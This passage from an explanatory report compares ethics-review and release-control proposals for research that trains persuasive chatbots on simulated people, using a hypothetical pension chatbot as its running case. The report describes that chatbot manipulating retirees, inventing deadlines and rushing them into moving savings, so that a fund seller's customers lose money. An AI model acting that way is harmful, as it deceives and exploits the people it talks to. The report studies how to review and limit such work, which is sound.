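4. Could the research perpetuate bias against the simulated group or harm it in other ways?

Simulating people would be enough to trigger this review, so the pension team would need it even if their study had no volunteers. Lin leaves institutions to design the process and decide whether reviewers could refuse approval.

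None of the four questions is directly about the firm's customers. A reviewer might bring up the customers under the fourth, because they belong to the group the team simulated. But Lin is mainly worried about misrepresentation, such as inaccurate portrayals of mental illness that add to stigma. A team could simulate retirees fairly and still use the simulation to train a chatbot to rush them into a decision.

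The second question might protect customers indirectly. Lin accepts simulation for early exploration but wants researchers to check the results with real members of the community afterwards. If reviewers told the pension team to do this, the team would have human subjects and could no longer easily avoid a review board by skipping the volunteers. However, validation can also make the chatbot work better on real people. For example, if real retirees were less numerate than the simulated ones, the team could correct the simulation and train the chatbot on it.

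The main drawback would be having to review many harmless studies. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are ready for pilot studies, in which finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. A researcher who asked 50 simulated people whether a questionnaire was confusing would have to answer the same four questions as the pension team. Reviewers could add a fifth question, which Lin does not propose, about whether the study is developing a way to influence people. They could then clear most studies quickly and spend their time on the rest.

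### Conditions for using simulations in policy

The preconditions Luo and colleagues propose would apply only to policy decisions, for example if a ministry used the pension team's simulated retirees to plan a savings campaign.

Retirees would take part at three points. They would help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone built the simulation. They would then compare the simulation with their own experience, and Luo and colleagues would treat a mismatch as a failure of the model. Finally, they would receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation before the results informed a recommendation.

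The first point could matter most because changing the measured outcome there could change what the chatbot learns. A retiree, for example, might object that the simulation measures whether people move their savings but not whether they regret it a year later. A chatbot tuned only for agreement would not learn to avoid causing that regret.

The ministry would still decide whether to run the campaign, and neither the retirees nor the independent validators could veto it. The process would take considerable effort, because the ministry would have to work with retirees from the beginning instead of asking for comments at the end.

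Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish a report on each simulation and keep it up to date. The report would cover who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, and how others have used it since, including the failures. The pension team could easily write the first version. Updating it would be harder, because a firm that had downloaded the simulated retirees to practise selling to them would have no reason to tell the team.

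### Rules for simulated focus groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the rules for political parties that Novelli described to Karpas. Under these rules, the evidence a party needs when it wants to test a message depends on the stakes.

| Stakes | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal brainstorming | Simulated voters, even invented ones |
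| Medium | Drafting answers to common questions | Simulations based on real data, with some human answers to correct them |
| High | Paid advertising or targeting | Simulations corrected with human answers, then live groups or experiments before the party uses the message |

"Stakes" here means the damage if the simulation is wrong. A false claim about an opponent could therefore meet even the strictest requirements if it worked on real people.

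Novelli and colleagues deal with deliberate misuse separately, by ruling out three uses however accurate the simulation is:

- simulating another party's voters to design attack messages
- using simulated voters to tune messages meant to stop particular groups from voting
- using simulated focus groups to make disinformation more effective

The first ban doesn't separate honest messages from manipulative ones very well. It would prevent a party from testing truthful criticism of an opponent's tax plan on simulations of that opponent's supporters. But none of the three bans would clearly prevent a party from exploiting its own supporters' fears with a message that contained nothing false.

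The party would apply these rules to itself. To make this more reliable, Novelli and colleagues recommend having different teams commission and interpret each simulation. Otherwise, a faction could keep running simulations until one supported its preferred policy, which they call "results shopping". They also recommend keeping records, letting an internal group request human focus groups, and having outsiders audit high-stakes uses. They acknowledge that the bans are not self-enforcing. An external audit could help, but only if it covered the messages as well as the accuracy of the simulation.

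The rules would slow a campaign down, because human focus groups take weeks to organise while a simulation can be ready within hours. Novelli and colleagues think parties should accept the delay partly for their own sake. Staff who stop running live groups gradually lose the ability to interpret them, for instance to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

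Stanford University has reviewed research for harm to society since 2020. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language research, notes that such reviews are rare in machine learning.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain how Stanford's Ethics and Society Review worked in its first year:

1. Researchers who applied to a large AI grant programme at the university submitted a statement of at least a page with their proposal. It described the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how the project's design would reduce them.
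2. The grant programme chose the proposals it wanted to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each of these, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The full panel discussed the most worrying ones.
4. The panel either cleared a project or asked the researchers to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel made a recommendation, and the programme released the money only after the process was complete.

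Applying for the grant triggers the review, whether or not the study involves people. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the programme makes the final decision. Unlike a conference checklist, the review takes place before the researchers have committed to a design.

Under this system, the pension team would have to consider its customers. Applicants are instructed to imagine that "a company outside of your control decides to replicate" their work, which is close to what the fund seller does. Arguing that this is unlikely would not be enough. Early statements often named a risk and then played it down, so the organisers began requiring researchers to explain how they would address it.

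#### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and eventually supported every one. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the 35 lead researchers on the seed projects, and 23 answered. Of these, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those who had not needed to respond to the panel would go through it again only if required.

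These figures show that researchers accepted the review, but they are weaker evidence that it changed much research. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts and had no comparison group to show what they would have done otherwise. Some had applied to the programme because of the ethics process. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four named a specific part of their project that they had changed, including one who reorganised the research around privacy. The evaluation did not measure whether any project caused less harm as a result.

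Two of the projects show how much the panel was willing to accept. One team planned to analyse satellite and similar images for environmental purposes. It recognised that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panel pointed out that naming the risk would not prevent it, but did not ask for a response. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer might misuse. The panel cleared the project after the team promised, among other things, to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every paper. A similar promise from the pension team might help readers recognise manipulation, but it would not stop the fund seller from getting the chatbot.

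#### Later experience and costs

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61% of the institute's projects, so the panel has plenty of experience with the kind of risk the pension chatbot poses.

In one of these projects, a team wanted to build a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing its statement, the team realised that someone could use the tool to find poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged the team to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. This led the panel to develop a framework for addressing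 misuse of AI in biomedicine. A persuasion project could lead to a similar framework, since few universities have any guidance on releasing a manipulative chatbot.

Review mainly requires experts' time. If two people read each of 160 proposals, they do 320 readings, plus meetings and correspondence. This is a small expense compared with the proposals, which averaged roughly $400,000, but the readers have to know enough to be useful. Stanford HAI suggests that adding one or two people to an existing grant panel may take less time than setting up a separate review. The burden on researchers seems tolerable. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad ways to use their technology, and nobody interviewed thought the statement should be shorter.

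#### Does it become paperwork?

A required statement can easily become a formality. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that researchers tend to describe the impact of their work optimistically, possibly because they expect reviewers to judge what they write. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, who see it as a hurdle to clear before they can start.

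Stanford's process partly avoids this because panel members reply to what researchers write. When the panel asked an earth scientist about sharing findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities, the scientist explained that living near an ice sheet did not necessarily mean being more affected. The panel accepted this, and the scientist was relieved not to have to invent an answer for a form. But a medical researcher complained that the process did not help with the hardest part, deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms, and the pension team would need help with that decision.

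Dawson and colleagues propose adding a review after the research. This would suit persuader models well, because nobody knows at the application stage what a chatbot will learn to say. Under Stanford's original plan, the panel would look at each project again when the researchers submitted their annual grant report. But the pension team could train and release its chatbot before the first report was due.

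### Consumer subject review boards

Stanford's review cannot cover companies that pay for their own research. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, offered a thought experiment in which companies that study their customers would have boards similar to those that review university research. The paper appeared the year before Facebook's emotion experiment became public.

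The fund seller would then have to consult a consumer subject review board before trying the chatbot on its customers. The board might not review the simulated stage, because an invented retiree is not a consumer. Digital twins built from customers' records would be easier to include, because building them would be a big data project, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Talking Consumer Subject Review Boards with Ryan Calo* describes the boards as a possible framework for such projects.

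Whether such a board could refuse a project would depend on who gave it its powers. A company's own board can stop a product only if the company lets it, and the company can abolish the board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives the example of Axon, which makes police equipment. Axon's ethics board effectively ended in June 2022 after three years, and the company later announced a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. A law could give boards more independence, but legislators would have to decide which companies and experiments it covered.

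A board could be useful even without a veto. In Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo says that Facebook would have fared better with a board because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why the experiment was approved. In the pension case, a regulator could use such a record to check whether anyone at the firm had read the chatbot's transcripts. Calo also mentions Peter Swire's work on a financial privacy law that required companies to disclose their practices. Swire says the law improved privacy by making companies examine those practices, not by informing consumers. Similarly, a fund seller that had to describe its chatbot to a board would have to find out what the chatbot says.

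Companies test advertising so often that reviewing every test would take a lot of time. If a firm ran 1,000 tests a year and two people spent half an hour reviewing each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one employee's working year. Most of that time would go on button colours and subject lines. A board could avoid this by approving routine tests as a group and individually reviewing only those that concern important decisions, such as moving a pension. It would also need to check a few of the routine tests, because a firm might describe a manipulative chatbot as a minor website change.

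After the Facebook controversy, Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome built on Calo's idea, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* describes. Their paper covers ethical structures for data research outside universities in general, not specifically persuasion.

### Controlled release

A review that allows a study can still limit who gets its products. For the pension chatbot, the options range from a public download to no release at all, with three possibilities in between:

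- **A restrictive licence:** Anyone can download the chatbot but must agree not to use it for sales. This costs almost nothing but is hard to enforce.
- **Registered access:** Researchers apply for a copy and explain what they want it for. The team can turn down a fund seller, but cannot easily control a copy after sending it.
- **Hosted access:** The chatbot stays on the university's computers and approved users send it messages. The team can see how they use it and cut them off.

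These options combine practices from other AI research, and applying them to the pension case is an inference, not a published proposal. The controls would take effect once the team decided to share the chatbot. The team could run them itself, or a funder could make them a condition of the grant, as Horizon Europe's reviewers can. Either way, someone would have to judge applications, even after the grant had ended and the students who built the chatbot had left.

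Controls can be worthwhile even if some firms get around them. In the earlier example, 200 firms used the chatbot and their customers lost €125 million. Suppose the team published its method but kept the chatbot private, and only 20 of those firms had the skill to build their own. The loss would fall to €12.5 million. This assumes that none of the 20 shared its version. A single public copy would undo most of the benefit.

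Registered or hosted access would let researchers keep testing defences against manipulation, but waiting for permission would slow them down. Either system would also favour people at well-known universities over independent researchers, whose purposes are harder to verify. The team could reduce this problem by publishing a description of the tactics the chatbot learned, with examples, so that nobody would need access just to understand them.

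#### Accurate simulated targets

Simulated retirees may need controls too, because a firm could use them to train a persuader. A safety team might use the same retirees to test whether a new chatbot is manipulative before customers use it, and a more accurate simulation is more useful to both.

Hosted access could help here because testing usually takes far fewer conversations than training. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their trained persuader on only 120 scenarios. A limit of a few hundred conversations per user would therefore allow a basic safety test but make training much harder.

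A determined firm could get around the limit by opening several accounts, or by using the replies to train its own imitation of the simulated retiree. The limit also would not stop the firm from comparing ten finished sales messages. If the simulated retirees were digital twins of real people, the team would need to keep them private to protect those people.

### A staged review before release

The proposals could also be combined into the following scheme, which is an inference from them and does not appear in any of them. Review would start when a team has optimised a technique for its effect on what people believe or do and also plans to release it or use it on people.

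The team would need no approval while it worked only with simulated participants. It would record what the training rewarded and how it built the simulated participants, and keep a sample of the conversations. Before releasing the chatbot or trying it on anyone, the team would show these records to an outside reviewer, who would also talk to the chatbot. The reviewer could clear the chatbot for public release, require controlled access, or advise against release. A year later, the team would report any misuse it knew of, and the reviewer could change the conditions for future users.

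The main advantage over reviewing a grant application is that the chatbot exists by this point, so the reviewer can check whether it invents deadlines and doesn't have to guess. The reviewer's decision would be binding only if a funder or university made it so, for example by withholding the last part of a grant until the review was complete.

The table shows how the two conditions would apply to different projects.

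| Project | Optimised for effect? | Released or used on people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people test a questionnaire for confusing wording | No | Yes | No review |
| A team trains a manipulative chatbot to test a detector and keeps it private | Yes | No | Records only |
| The pension team publishes its chatbot | Yes | Yes | Review |
| A charity ranks 40 subject lines on simulated donors and sends the best | Yes | Yes | Review, unless exempt |

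As the charity example shows, the scheme could easily end up covering ordinary advertising. It could exempt finished messages that a person has read and checked for accuracy, unless they concern a serious decision about money, health or voting. A chatbot would not qualify, because nobody can read all its messages beforehand. The exemption would let through some manipulation that contains no false statement, but reviewing every email campaign would leave reviewers less time for more dangerous projects.

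Defensive research would mostly be unaffected, because a team could build a manipulative chatbot and test a detector against it without seeking approval. Papers would be harder to handle when the technique is itself a piece of text. If a study's most effective message about vaccines is two sentences long, printing it in the paper also releases it. Requiring approval for such a paper would let reviewers censor findings, while exempting it would let anyone copy the message. It would probably be better to exempt papers and ask authors to describe the most harmful messages without printing them in full, although this would make their results somewhat harder to check.

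Some teams might also move their work to a company or a country without this kind of review. The scheme would not cover a firm that trained its own chatbot and never applied for a grant. For a university team, though, one review before release would be much less trouble than moving a project abroad. Teams that did move could still face rules when they deployed a chatbot. EU consumer law, for example, protects European customers wherever the chatbot was trained. The greater danger is that a slow or hostile review would persuade researchers to drop the subject and leave it to companies.

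### The proposals in the pension case

The table assumes that the team uses only invented retirees and wants to release its chatbot without a human trial.

| Proposal | Would it cover the team? | Who decides? | Could they stop the release? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's wider institutional review | Yes, because the team simulates people | The university | Depends on how the university designs the review | Reviewing many harmless studies |
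| Luo and colleagues' preconditions | Only if the simulation informs policy | The policymaker, with retirees taking part | No | Involving retirees from start to finish |
| Novelli and colleagues' rules | No, they cover political parties | The party | No | Live focus groups and audits |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Yes, if the team applies for a grant that requires it | The funder, on a panel's advice | The funder could refuse the grant or attach conditions | Expert time |
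| Calo's consumer boards | No, but they could cover the firm | The board or the company | No, but a board with enough power could stop the firm from using the chatbot | Slower product tests |
| Controlled release (inferred) | Yes, when the team shares the chatbot | The team or its funder | Yes, they could turn away individual users | Managing access for years |
| Staged review (inferred) | Yes, before release | An outside reviewer | Yes, if a funder or the university makes the decision binding | Reading transcripts and testing the chatbot |
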